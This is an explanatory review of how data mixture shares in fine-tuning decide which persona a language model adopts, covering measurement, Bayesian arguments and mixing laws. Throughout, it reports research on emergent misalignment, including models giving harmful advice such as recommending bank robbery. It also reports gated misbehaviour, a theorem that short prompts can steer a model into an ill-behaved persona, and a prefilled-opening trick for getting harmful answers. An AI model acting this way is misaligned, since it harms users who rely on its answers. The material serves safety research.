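# How data mixture proportions determine which persona dominates a fine-tuned model

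## What a mixture share and a persona are, and how each is measured

Developers rarely fine-tune a language model on one kind of text. They might mix ordinary questions and answers with a fictional character's dialogue or posts from a web forum. The *mixture share* of a source is its fraction of the training set, counted in examples unless tokens are specified. A token is the unit of text that a model takes in and produces, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. These shares, also called data mixture proportions, affect which character the finished model shows, how much of its earlier ability it keeps, and whether the character appears on tasks that were not part of the training. Much of the interest in mixture shares is in whether a character takes over once its share passes some threshold or grows steadily from the first few examples.

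### How training works

During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting this text well requires some model of the people who wrote it; continuing a forum thread, for example, means simulating its participants, including their goals and writing styles. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Chat models have already gone through a round of this, and the persona they show before any further fine-tuning is the *default assistant*.

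Both stages usually minimise *cross-entropy loss*. For each token the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, so text to which the model gives low probability affects the weights most at first. This includes text from an *extreme-style corpus*, whose voice differs strongly from the default assistant's.

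Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The adapted model uses W + cBA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin trained matrices and c is a fixed scale. The inner dimension that B and A share is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used rank 32 on eight models with downloadable weights. Other experimenters have used ranks as low as 1.

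### Personas and the behaviours around them

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines a *persona* as a consistent pattern of behaviour that can be briefly described, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". When asked which skateboarding tricks a learner should attempt first, the paper's unsafe persona recommends stair sets, the bigger the better, and no protective gear. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, including traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person can write formally at work and casually to friends, as long as their values stay consistent.

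The two definitions treat style differently. If a model picks up forum slang but gives the same advice as before, it has a new persona by the first definition, since "talks like a forum poster" briefly describes a consistent pattern. By the second definition, it may have only a new register. The first, broader definition is more useful for mixtures, because people who fine-tune on a character's dialogue often want only the voice. But under it, two models can have the same persona and give quite different advice.

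The *expression rate* is the fraction of sampled answers in which a judge finds the persona. *Leakage* occurs when a trained persona appears on prompts unlike those used to train it. For example, Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and got unsafe answers about do-it-yourself repairs.

*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It is related to leakage but more extreme. Betley and colleagues first found it in models fine-tuned on insecure code. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, and when they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, it listed robbing a bank first.

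Fine-tuning can cost a model some of its earlier ability, which researchers call *forgetting*. *Replay* means adding back some of the original kind of training text to limit this loss. For instance, a developer with 1,000 lines of a pirate's dialogue might mix in 1,000 ordinary web documents or general instructions. The added text also lowers the pirate's mixture share, so replay can affect both the model's ability and its persona.

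### What "10% of the data" can mean

If a fine-tuning set has 100 persona examples of 800 tokens each and 900 ordinary examples of 200 tokens each, the persona makes up 10% of the examples but about 31% of the tokens (80,000 of 260,000). If the persona's share of examples is s and its examples are r times as long as the others, its share of tokens is sr / (sr + 1 − s). If the persona examples were instead a quarter as long as the others, they would still be 10% of the examples but under 3% of the tokens.

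Gaps of this size occur in real mixtures. Minder and colleagues inserted first-person reflections averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of their pretraining documents, so the reflections made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. The gap is smaller in their fine-tuning sets. In the default set, 10% of the 300,000 conversations begin with safety prompts, but the published token counts imply that these conversations hold only about 5% of the tokens. In the version where safety conversations are 60% of the total, the same calculation puts them at 43% of the tokens, which makes them a majority by conversation count but a minority by token count.

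The persona's share also depends on which tokens count toward the loss. Fine-tuning code commonly *masks* the prompt, which means the model sees the prompt but it is left out of the loss. Domingues and colleagues, for example, trained on the assistant's responses alone. In the invented set above, if every prompt is 100 tokens long, the persona supplies 70,000 of the 160,000 answer tokens, or 44%. If its examples were long forum threads with 100-token replies, it would supply 10%. Masking can also be partial. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) note in *Instruction Fine-Tuning* that some commercial services have let users give prompt tokens a fractional weight, and they found that the weight affected benchmark scores for models trained on short answers.

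An *epoch* is one pass through the data. Training for more epochs on the whole mixture adds training steps on each source without changing the shares, whereas repeating only the persona data increases its share.

| What is counted | Persona part | Ordinary part | Persona share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| All tokens | 80,000 | 180,000 | 31% |
| Answer tokens, with 100-token prompts | 70,000 | 90,000 | 44% |
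| All tokens, persona part seen three times | 240,000 | 180,000 | 57% |

How much each source weighs in training depends on how the code averages the loss, as well as on the number of tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for turning base models into assistants, contrasts weighting each token equally with weighting each example equally. Ignoring masking, the invented persona has 31% of the weight if tokens count equally and 10% if examples do. Some developers use both methods. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes fine-tuning that averages over tokens in the first stage and over conversations in the second, to reduce the dominance of long outputs. Others have switched methods by accident. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common bug that averages the loss inside each small batch and then averages those averages. With one example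 per small batch, this weights each example equally. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same file and both report a persona share of 10%, while one gives the persona three times as much weight as the other.

Differences in answer length can also mislead when a model is trained on datasets in sequence, because equal numbers of examples can be unequal amounts of training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again. According to the abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, though the body of the paper states this less clearly.

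### Expression, ability and leakage are separate outcomes

A change in mixture share can move persona expression, retained ability and leakage by different amounts, or move only one of them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, matched the original model's. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This is a case of *gating*, in which a model shows a learned behavior only when the prompt resembles the data it learned the behavior from.

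Researchers measure retained ability either by the loss on held-out ordinary text or by benchmarks that need no judge. Domingues and colleagues used three benchmarks, for science questions, grade-school mathematics and instruction following, and flagged any model that lost more than five percentage points while its misalignment rose. The model with the largest behavioural change, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 points on average, so reduced ability may explain part of its result. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points, but its behaviour changed far less.

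Measuring leakage requires test prompts from outside the training domain, so researchers have to decide where that domain ends. Domingues and colleagues sorted their test items into 15 subject areas and dropped those that matched the fine-tuning data. For example, they did not test a model trained on insecure code with requests for malware. The boundary is harder to draw for a style such as a pirate's voice, which can be used to answer any question, than for training data on one subject, such as bad medical advice. For a style, "unlike the training prompts" has to refer to the format or topic of the request.

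### How a judge turns answers into a rate

Because there are tens of thousands of answers to grade, researchers give each one to a second language model, the *judge*, along with a rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues had the judge choose one of three labels: consistent with the persona, inconsistent with it, or degenerate, meaning garbled or badly repetitive. Other teams ask for scores from 0 to 100 and then apply cut-offs. Domingues and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its behaviour score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. They average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, instead of drawing a single score. If the judge puts 60% on a behaviour score of 20 and 40% on a score of 40, the average is 28, which is below the cut-off for misalignment, but a single draw would be above it two times in five.

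The measured misalignment rate depends heavily on the judge and the scoring rules. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored one fixed set of answers with different judges and different rules for scores that land exactly on a cut-off, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons made with a single judge are more stable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) re-scored 509,453 judged answers at five cut-offs between 20 and 40, and the direction of change stayed the same in more than 96% of runs. A rising curve within one experiment is therefore more reliable than a claim that two experiments crossed 5% at different mixture shares.

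The choice of questions affects the measured rate as much as the choice of judge. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports every rate with the question set that produced it, which is a good practice. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on eight widely used questions but still showed more discrimination on a larger test. Small samples can also hide a low rate. A model that expresses a persona in 3% of answers has about a one in twenty chance of never showing the persona in 100 answers, so a measured rate of 0% at a small mixture share may only mean that there were too few samples.

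*Sampling temperature* controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, lower settings favour the most likely ones, and at temperature 0 it always takes the top choice. If the first word of an answer decides whether the rest is in character, and the model gives the in-character word a probability of 20%, the expression rate is 20% at temperature 1, about 12% at 0.7, and zero at 0. If training raises that probability to 60%, the rate at temperature 0 jumps to 100%. Real answers involve many such choices, but low-temperature sampling can still make a gradual change in the model look like a threshold. Dubiński and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and Mukherjee and colleagues at 0.7, which is one more reason not to compare their percentages directly.

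A persona's measured rate depends on how incoherent answers are counted. If 30 of 100 answers are garbled and 14 of the remaining 70 show the persona, the rate is 14% of all answers or 20% of the coherent ones. Domingues and colleagues exclude incoherent answers, while Mukherjee and colleagues discard a whole evaluation if a quarter or more of its answers are degenerate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, resample whenever an answer is off-topic, garbled, a refusal, or satirical and absurd. Excluding satirical and absurd answers makes sense in a study of malice, but with a model trained on 4chan posts it could discard the answers that show the persona.

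### Most of the evidence concerns bad answers

Most controlled sweeps of mixture share vary the proportion of wrong or harmful answers, and few vary the share of a style. Wang and colleagues mixed correct with incorrect advice, and Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful chat. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) varies the kind of style but not its share. It takes one set of risky advice and rewrites the assistant's answers in German, in Shakespearean English, in rhyme and in capital letters, so that the transfer of style and the transfer of misalignment can be measured separately.

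There is some reason to expect bad answers and distinctive styles to affect a model in similar ways. Marks and colleagues describe fine-tuning as shifting the assistant towards whatever sort of character would have written the training answers, and that should hold for rude answers as much as for dangerous ones. But a poisoned recipe may differ from a safe one in a single ingredient, while a pirate's dialect marks nearly every sentence, so training data with 10% pirate answers probably shifts the model much more than data with 10% poisoned recipes. A threshold measured on bad answers is therefore at best a rough guide to the share at which a model would adopt a style.

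## What a well-fitted model should do with a mixed corpus

Before turning to experiments, it is useful to work out what a model would do if it learned a mixture perfectly. Suppose a share w of the training examples comes from a persona P, such as a pirate's dialogue, and the rest comes from the default assistant A. The two sources differ in their prompts as well as their answers. Let p(x|P) be the probability that a persona example has the prompt x, and p(x|A) the probability that an ordinary example has it. By Bayes' rule, an example with prompt x comes from the persona with probability

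w·p(x|P) / [w·p(x|P) + (1−w)·p(x|A)].

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a model that fits the mixture perfectly answers x in the persona's voice with exactly this probability. This idealisation assumes unlimited data and capacity, training that runs until the loss can fall no further, and no influence from earlier training.

The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds of the persona against the assistant are w/(1−w) multiplied by R, where R = p(x|P)/p(x|A) is how many times more likely the prompt is in the persona's data than in the ordinary data. If the persona's share of the data is 10%, w/(1−w) is 1/9. A prompt that is equally likely in both sources leaves the odds at 1 to 9, so the persona appears 10% of the time. If the prompt is fifty times more likely in the persona's data, the odds are 50 to 9 and the persona appears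 about 85% of the time. If it is fifty times more likely in the ordinary data, the odds are 1 to 450 and the persona appears about 0.2% of the time.

| R for the prompt | Persona rate at a 1% share | At a 10% share | At a 30% share | Share at which the persona reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 85% | 96% | 2% |
| 9 | 8% | 50% | 79% | 10% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 1/50 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 98% |

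The overlap between the two sets of prompts therefore matters as much as the share. Raising the share from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, and so does switching to a prompt that is 11 times more typical of the persona's data. If the pirate data answers the same questions as the ordinary data, R = 1 for every prompt and the expression rate equals the share. If the pirate's prompts are all about ships and the ordinary ones never are, a perfect model talks like a pirate only about ships, whatever the share.

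A well-fitted model's persona rate, averaged over prompts drawn from the whole training mixture, is exactly w. The rate can exceed w on a test set only if the test prompts resemble the persona's data more than a typical training prompt does.

### Decoding and the first words of an answer

The rates in the table hold at temperature 1. Lower temperatures favour the likelier voice. If the first word decides whether an answer is in character, as in the earlier example, and each voice has one possible opening, sampling at temperature T raises the odds between the voices to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 81, so a persona with a 10% share appears in 1.2% of answers. At temperature 0, the expression rate for prompts with R = 1 stays at zero until the share reaches one half, then jumps to 100% just above it. The last column of the table gives the share at which the jump occurs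 for other values of R. A real test set contains prompts with many values of R, so its average expression rate rises in small steps even at temperature 0.

The jump comes at one half only if each voice has a single opening. Suppose the pirate starts equally often with "Arr", "Ahoy" and "Avast", while the assistant always starts with "Sure". Each pirate opening then gets a third of the pirate's probability. If the pirate's share of the corpus is 60%, each of its openings has a probability of 20% and "Sure" has 40%, so the model still answers as the assistant. It answers as the pirate only when the pirate's share is above 75%.

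Once the model has produced the first word, that word is also evidence of which character is speaking. If "Arr" is 200 times likelier from the pirate than from the assistant, it moves the odds of the pirate from 1 to 9 to 200 to 9, and the rest of the answer is in the pirate's voice with a probability of 96%. A perfect model trained on 10% pirate dialogue therefore answers entirely as a pirate one time in ten, rather than giving every answer a slight pirate flavour. If a fine-tuned model's answers are all mildly piratical, it has blended the two sources, and the formula does not describe it.

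*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that real models have turning points where replacing one token with a likely alternative changes the outcome of the whole text, while most other tokens change only the wording. Marks and colleagues describe a familiar way people use this effect to get harmful answers from a chat model. They write a compliant opening for it, such as a promise to help, and the model continues from there. But a model doesn't always stick to its opening. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 began its reply with "No" and reversed itself in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on simple arithmetic questions, which conflicts with the assistant's knowledge.

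The importance of the first word also affects how to count the persona's share. The invented set from the previous section has 100 persona answers of 700 tokens and 900 ordinary answers of 100 tokens, so the persona supplies 44% of the answer tokens. But each answer has only one first word. If the two sources have the same prompts and training weights all answer tokens equally, a perfect model opens in character 10% of the time. If training instead weights all examples equally, each token of a long answer, including the first, counts for less, and the figure drops to 1.6%.

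### The same arithmetic applied to prompts

Researchers have tested this kind of formula mostly on prompts given to a finished model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with statements as a particular persona would, for example a psychopath. They also pushed the model's internal activations towards or away from the persona. They modelled the log odds of an in-character answer as the sum of a starting value, a term for the examples and a term for the push. On settings held out from the fit, the predictions correlated with Llama's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. The probabilities followed an S-curve, rising fastest near even odds.

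Under Bayes' rule, independent cues multiply, so if a greeting and a topic are each seven times as common in the pirate's prompts, a prompt with both has R = 49. In Bigelow and colleagues' model, however, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples add less than the first. The formula also fits average behaviour better than the raw data, and it covers only two alternatives at a time. Because the weights never changed, the result supports the arithmetic for combining cues but doesn't show how a persona's share of the training data becomes a starting value.

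Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a similar decomposition to show how little protection a small starting value gives. They write a model's distribution over text as αP₋ + (1−α)P₊, where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. They suggest that the components could correspond to different sources of training text, in which case α plays the part of w. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. Let β be a lower bound on the average evidence, in natural-log units, that each sentence written by P₋ gives for P₋ over P₊. Their first theorem is that some prompt of

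(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the bad level that defines P₋, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Reducing α helps only a little because it enters through a logarithm. Cutting it from 10% to 1% adds 2.3 to the bracket, which at β = 5 is less than half a sentence of extra prompt. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for log 1/α, so α is at most about one in 65 million. Even then, the prompt length given by the theorem for ε = 0.1 is only one to seven sentences.

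One test of this mechanism used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that had been fine-tuned to be disagreeable. The copy wrote prompts, which were fed to the original model, and the original turned disagreeable after roughly three sentences. During the shift, its answers fell into two distinct kinds, some disagreeable and others trying to avoid being disagreeable. This is what we would expect if the model were a mixture of separate personas rather than a single blended one. In a longer conversation, each well-behaved reply is evidence for the well-behaved persona, P₊, so a user needs more text to make the model misbehave.

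The decomposition assumes almost nothing, since any distribution can be split into two parts. The main assumption is that P₋ stays ill-behaved after every possible prompt, including one that ends in an apology and a change of heart. Ordinary text contains many villains who repent, and P₊ has to account for them. That makes P₊ more like P₋ on villainous openings, which lowers β and lengthens the prompt that the theorem requires. Wolf and colleagues also note that they could not extract a model's true components, so their disagreeable copy is a stand-in. They did not vary the training data, so the theorem gives no way to predict α from the share of bad text.

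### Starting points and early stopping

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already gives nearly all its probability to the default assistant, and it stops after a limited number of steps. A toy model with one adjustable number illustrates the effect. Let the number be the log odds of answering in the persona's voice, the same for all prompts. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is then the current persona probability minus w, so each step raises the log odds by the learning rate times the gap between w and that probability. If the persona starts at 0.01%, then 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 give these rates:

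| Persona share | Rate after 1,000 steps | Rate when fully fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Someone who saw only the middle column could easily report a threshold between 10% and 20%, although the fully fitted curve is a straight line. Training ten times longer would remove the apparent threshold. Real models have billions of weights and better optimisers, so these numbers don't apply to them. But a sweep that stops every run after the same number of steps can produce a threshold that reflects the length of training.

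The toy model also can't tell prompts apart, so it shows the persona at the same rate everywhere. A model has to learn both how the persona talks and what separates the two sets of prompts to reach the first table's 0.2% on prompts typical of the ordinary data. Marks and colleagues argue that deep learning tends to adapt existing mechanisms, much as evolution turned one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. If a model can already play a reckless adviser, it may be easier for fine-tuning to make it play one everywhere than to teach it a new rule that covers only medical questions. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o fits this account, though the poisoned-recipe model shows that models can also learn narrow rules.

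Stopping training at the right moment does not obviously separate the two lessons. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None improved broad alignment without raising training loss.

The starting model matters most on prompts that the fine-tuning data doesn't cover. If every example is bad medical advice, then w = 1 and the formula predicts a bad answer to every prompt, even one about poetry. Real models fine-tuned this way still behave well on most unrelated prompts, and that good behavior must come from what they learned before fine-tuning.

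### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues include that earlier learning in their *persona selection model*, in which pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, including hypotheses that the assistant is helpful, rude, or manipulative. Each later training example is evidence that raises the weight of hypotheses under which the assistant would give that answer to that prompt and lowers the weight of those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can still change which character appears.

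In the persona selection model, the unknown is the assistant's character, and the whole training set is evidence about it, whereas in the baseline the unknown is the source of a single prompt, which changes from one prompt to the next. This can create a real threshold in the share of bad answers. Suppose the assistant must be either decent or malicious, a more rigid assumption than Marks and colleagues make, and that a decent assistant gives bad answers to 0.2% of prompts and a malicious one to 20%. Each bad answer in the training set then multiplies the odds of malice by 100, while each good answer multiplies the odds of decency by only about 1.25, because malicious characters give many good answers too. The evidence balances when about 4.6% of the answers are bad. With 1,000 examples and even starting odds, the final odds are more than a trillion to one for decency if 4% of the answers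 are bad, and hundreds of millions to one for malice if 5% are.

By contrast, a pirate persona might sound like a pirate in 99% of its answers and the default assistant in 1% of its own. An ordinary answer is then as strong evidence against the pirate persona as a pirate-sounding answer is for it, so the evidence balances when 50% of the answers in the corpus sound like a pirate. If this reasoning is roughly right, a persona whose style shows in almost every answer needs a far larger share of the corpus to dominate than one whose vice shows only occasionally.

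Both thresholds disappear if the model can represent characters between the two extremes. An assistant who talks like a pirate one time in ten fits a 10% mixture better than either extreme, and so does one who talks that way only about ships. Marks and colleagues say they are not claiming that the assistant is a single coherent character. Their account therefore allows a sharp threshold, but it would depend on which characters the model can easily represent, and they give no way to measure that.

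The best support for treating examples as evidence comes from cases where the same answers imply something different about the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite experiments with *inoculation prompting*, in which researchers trained models on the same insecure code but rewrote the prompts to ask for it. The resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. The share of insecure answers had not changed, but an assistant that writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.

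### Objections to persona selection

A reader of Marks and colleagues' essay objected in the comments that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as well. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, the theory's supporters could have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless and few are malicious. A co-author replied that the training examples do not look careless (by his estimate, around a sixth of them open a file's permissions to everyone without being asked) and that the right comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. This answers the objection about the direction of the change, but the theory still can't predict its size, because it specifies neither the starting odds nor the strength of each example, and predicting shares requires both.

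*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) comes closer to the advance prediction the reader also asked for. It describes taking a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuning it on two narrow kinds of safety data, harassment and illegal activity. The model then did better on safety categories that had been filtered out of the training data. When the narrow examples reflected consequentialist ethics, the model also agreed more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based ones, as one would expect if it had inferred a character from the examples.

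Other results suggest that fine-tuning does more than select a persona. Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to equate fine-tuning with Bayesian conditioning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its pretrained version typically gave each outcome a probability of about half. Training on the assistant's replies had thus also changed how the model wrote the user's text.

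Selection also assumes that fine-tuning leaves the characters intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that harmful fine-tuning can make them less distinct. Models fine-tuned on harmful data and given questionnaires to answer in various roles chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when they repeated a question in the same role. Inside the harmfully fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, the differences between roles spanned fewer dimensions than in the original model or in one fine-tuned on benign data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how coherent the new persona will be.

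The training method can affect the result even when the data stays the same, and Bayes' rule does not account for this. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. It identified a direction in the model's activations that causes broad misalignment, but whether fine-tuning used that direction depended on the method.

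The essay *role playing vs self modelling* questions whether personas compete on equal terms. A model playing the assistant encounters users, code interpreters and memory files that fit the role, while a model playing John F. Kennedy does not. In the formula, many real prompts have a low R for any persona other than the assistant, which gives the assistant an advantage that a count of training examples leaves out.

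Another commenter on the persona selection essay proposed an experiment that would measure some of the missing quantities. Researchers would train a model on documents about two invented assistants, John and Sam. Both like the beach, but John also likes football, while Sam prefers basketball. The researchers would then fine-tune the model to like the beach and find out how many more documents about John than about Sam it takes before the model reliably likes football.

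## Formulas and algorithms that relate mixture weights to loss

The theory of personas includes no tested formula for predicting how often a model will show a character at a given mixture share. Researchers have made more progress predicting an easier quantity, the loss on held-out text from each source. A *mixing law* is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the mixture shares. Nearly all mixing laws were fitted to pretraining runs on sources such as web pages, code and books, with shares counted in tokens.

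### Four mixing laws

Let h_j be the mixture share of source j, so that the shares of all K sources add up to 1, and let L_i be the model's loss on held-out text from source i. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose an exponential law:

L_i = c_i + k_i·exp(t_i1·h_1 + … + t_iK·h_K).

Here c_i is the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, k_i scales the part that the mixture affects, and t_ij is the effect of source j on source i. A negative t_ij means that more text from source j lowers the loss on source i. When Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad parts of the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, most sources had little effect on each other, but dialogue helped the model predict internet text, and code and mathematics made it worse at predicting prose.

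With only two sources, one share determines the other and the law needs a single exponent. Suppose a model's loss on posts from a web forum is 2.0 + 1.5·exp(−6h), where h is the forum's share and the coefficients are invented:

| Forum share | Loss on forum text | Part of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.50 | 0% |
| 1% | 3.41 | 6% |
| 10% | 2.82 | 45% |
| 25% | 2.33 | 78% |
| 50% | 2.07 | 95% |
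| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |

Raising the mixture weight from 0 to 25% produces about 78% of the gain. The curve is steepest at zero and flattens as the weight increases, so it has no threshold.

Adding forum posts raises the loss on ordinary text very little at first. If ordinary text follows the same curve in its own share, raising the forum's share from 0 to 25% adds only 0.013 to that loss. The best training share for a source can therefore be much larger than its share of the text the model will later predict. If forum posts are 5% of that later text, the average loss under these two curves is lowest when the forum makes up 25% of the training data. But the ideal model of the previous section, trained on that mixture, would answer like a forum poster a quarter of the time on prompts that are equally common in both sources. A developer who chooses shares by loss could therefore get far more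 of the persona than they wanted.

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include the size of the model and the length of training. Their additive law is

L_i = E_i + 1/(C_i1·h_1^γ_i1 + … + C_iK·h_K^γ_iK) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E_i is a floor, C_ij is the strength of source j's help with source i, and γ_ij controls how that help changes as the share of source j grows. A and α describe how the loss falls with model size, and B and β how it falls with training tokens. Since the mixture has its own separate term, the law implies that the same mixture is best at every scale. Shukor and colleagues also offer a joint law in which A and B depend on the shares, so the best mixture can change as models grow.

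BiMix, a law by Ge and colleagues, uses only the source's own share:

L_i = (B/D^β + E)·C/h_i^γ.

Each source has its own coefficients. B, β and E set how the loss falls over training, C sets its overall scale, and γ sets how quickly the loss falls as the source's share grows. Doubling the share divides the loss by 2^γ. The predicted loss is infinite at a share of zero, which is why Ye and colleagues decided against power laws in the share. Real models predict text from sources missing from their training data tolerably well, because they learn from related sources.

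The simplest law is the linear regression associated with *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025):

L_i = w_0 + w_1·h_1 + … + w_K·h_K.

The coefficient w_j is source j's contribution to the predicted loss per unit of share, and w_0 is a constant. Because the law is linear, the fiftieth percentage point of forum text affects the predicted loss as much as the first, and the predicted loss is always lowest when all the text comes from one source, unless there is a tie. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) explains that most uses of RegMix replace this linear law with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees and can fit curves.

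### Fitting a law with small training runs

To fit any of these laws, researchers train small models on a range of mixtures, record each model's loss on every source, and adjust the coefficients until the formula reproduces those losses. They then use the formula to find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss and train the large model on it.

Ye and colleagues first trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on GitHub code and web pages, using five shares of code from 25% to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from each loss, its logarithm fell linearly as the share rose, as the exponential law predicts. They then trained models on 32 mixtures of code, web pages and books, fitted the law to 24 of them and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code and under 0.01 for books and web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the range would have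 given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10.

The mixing law holds only for one model size and one length of training, so Ye and colleagues used two other fitted curves to extrapolate each mixture's loss, first to longer training and then to a larger model. They then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. Using runs with at most 410 million weights, they chose a mixture for a model with 1 billion. That model needed 73% as many steps to match one trained on the default mixture. They also used the two-source law to find the share of Python code at which a model's loss on its original text stayed level during further pretraining.

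Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The additive law's average error ranged from 0.31% on a filtered web collection to 2.09% on scientific papers. The joint law has more coefficients and fitted the small models more closely, but it did not always predict the larger models better. On GitHub code, its error at the larger sizes was 2.51%, compared with 1.17% for the additive law.

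The small models can also be too small to rank mixtures reliably. RegMix used 512 models of only 1 million parameters to choose among 17 sources. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared their rankings. The rank correlation was 0.73 for models with 1 million parameters and above 0.89 for those with 15 million or more. The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. The best type of regression depended on the number of runs, which may explain why earlier papers disagreed, but the exponential law gave the best downstream results overall.

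*Aioli*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), who call the exponential law log-linear, contains the best independent test of the law's shape. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of text sources and fitted the law to each. On average, the law explained 99.1% of the variation in loss between mixtures (R² = 0.991).

These experiments provide little evidence about small shares, which matter for studying personas. The two-source runs in *Aioli* covered shares from 10% to 90%, and Shukor and colleagues kept every source above a minimum of about 10%. The three-source grid of Ye and colleagues included zero, but the next share it tested was 12.5%. A sudden change at 2% could go unnoticed in all of these designs, and some pretraining experiments that focused on small shares have found abrupt jumps.

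### Why losses might follow these curves

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives a law from assumptions about what models learn. It treats the knowledge in each source as a list of skills, ordered from common to rare, with frequencies that fall as a power law. All sources share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each also has rare skills of its own. The model can learn only a limited number of skills, and training selects those that most reduce the loss on the mixture. The rare skills of different sources therefore compete for space, and raising one source's share can push out the rare skills of another.

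Even a skill that fits in the model can be learned badly if the model has seen it only a few times. Dai and Zheng add a noise term for this, which gives

L_i = c_i·x_i^(−b_i) + A_i·(D·h_i)^(−a_i) + E_i.

Here x_i is how far down source i's list of skills the model gets, which depends on all the shares and on the model's capacity. The constant c_i sets the size of the loss from missing skills, and b_i sets how fast that loss falls as the model learns more of them. D·h_i is the number of training examples from source i, A_i sets the size of the noise, and a_i sets how fast the noise falls with more data. E_i is again a floor on the loss.

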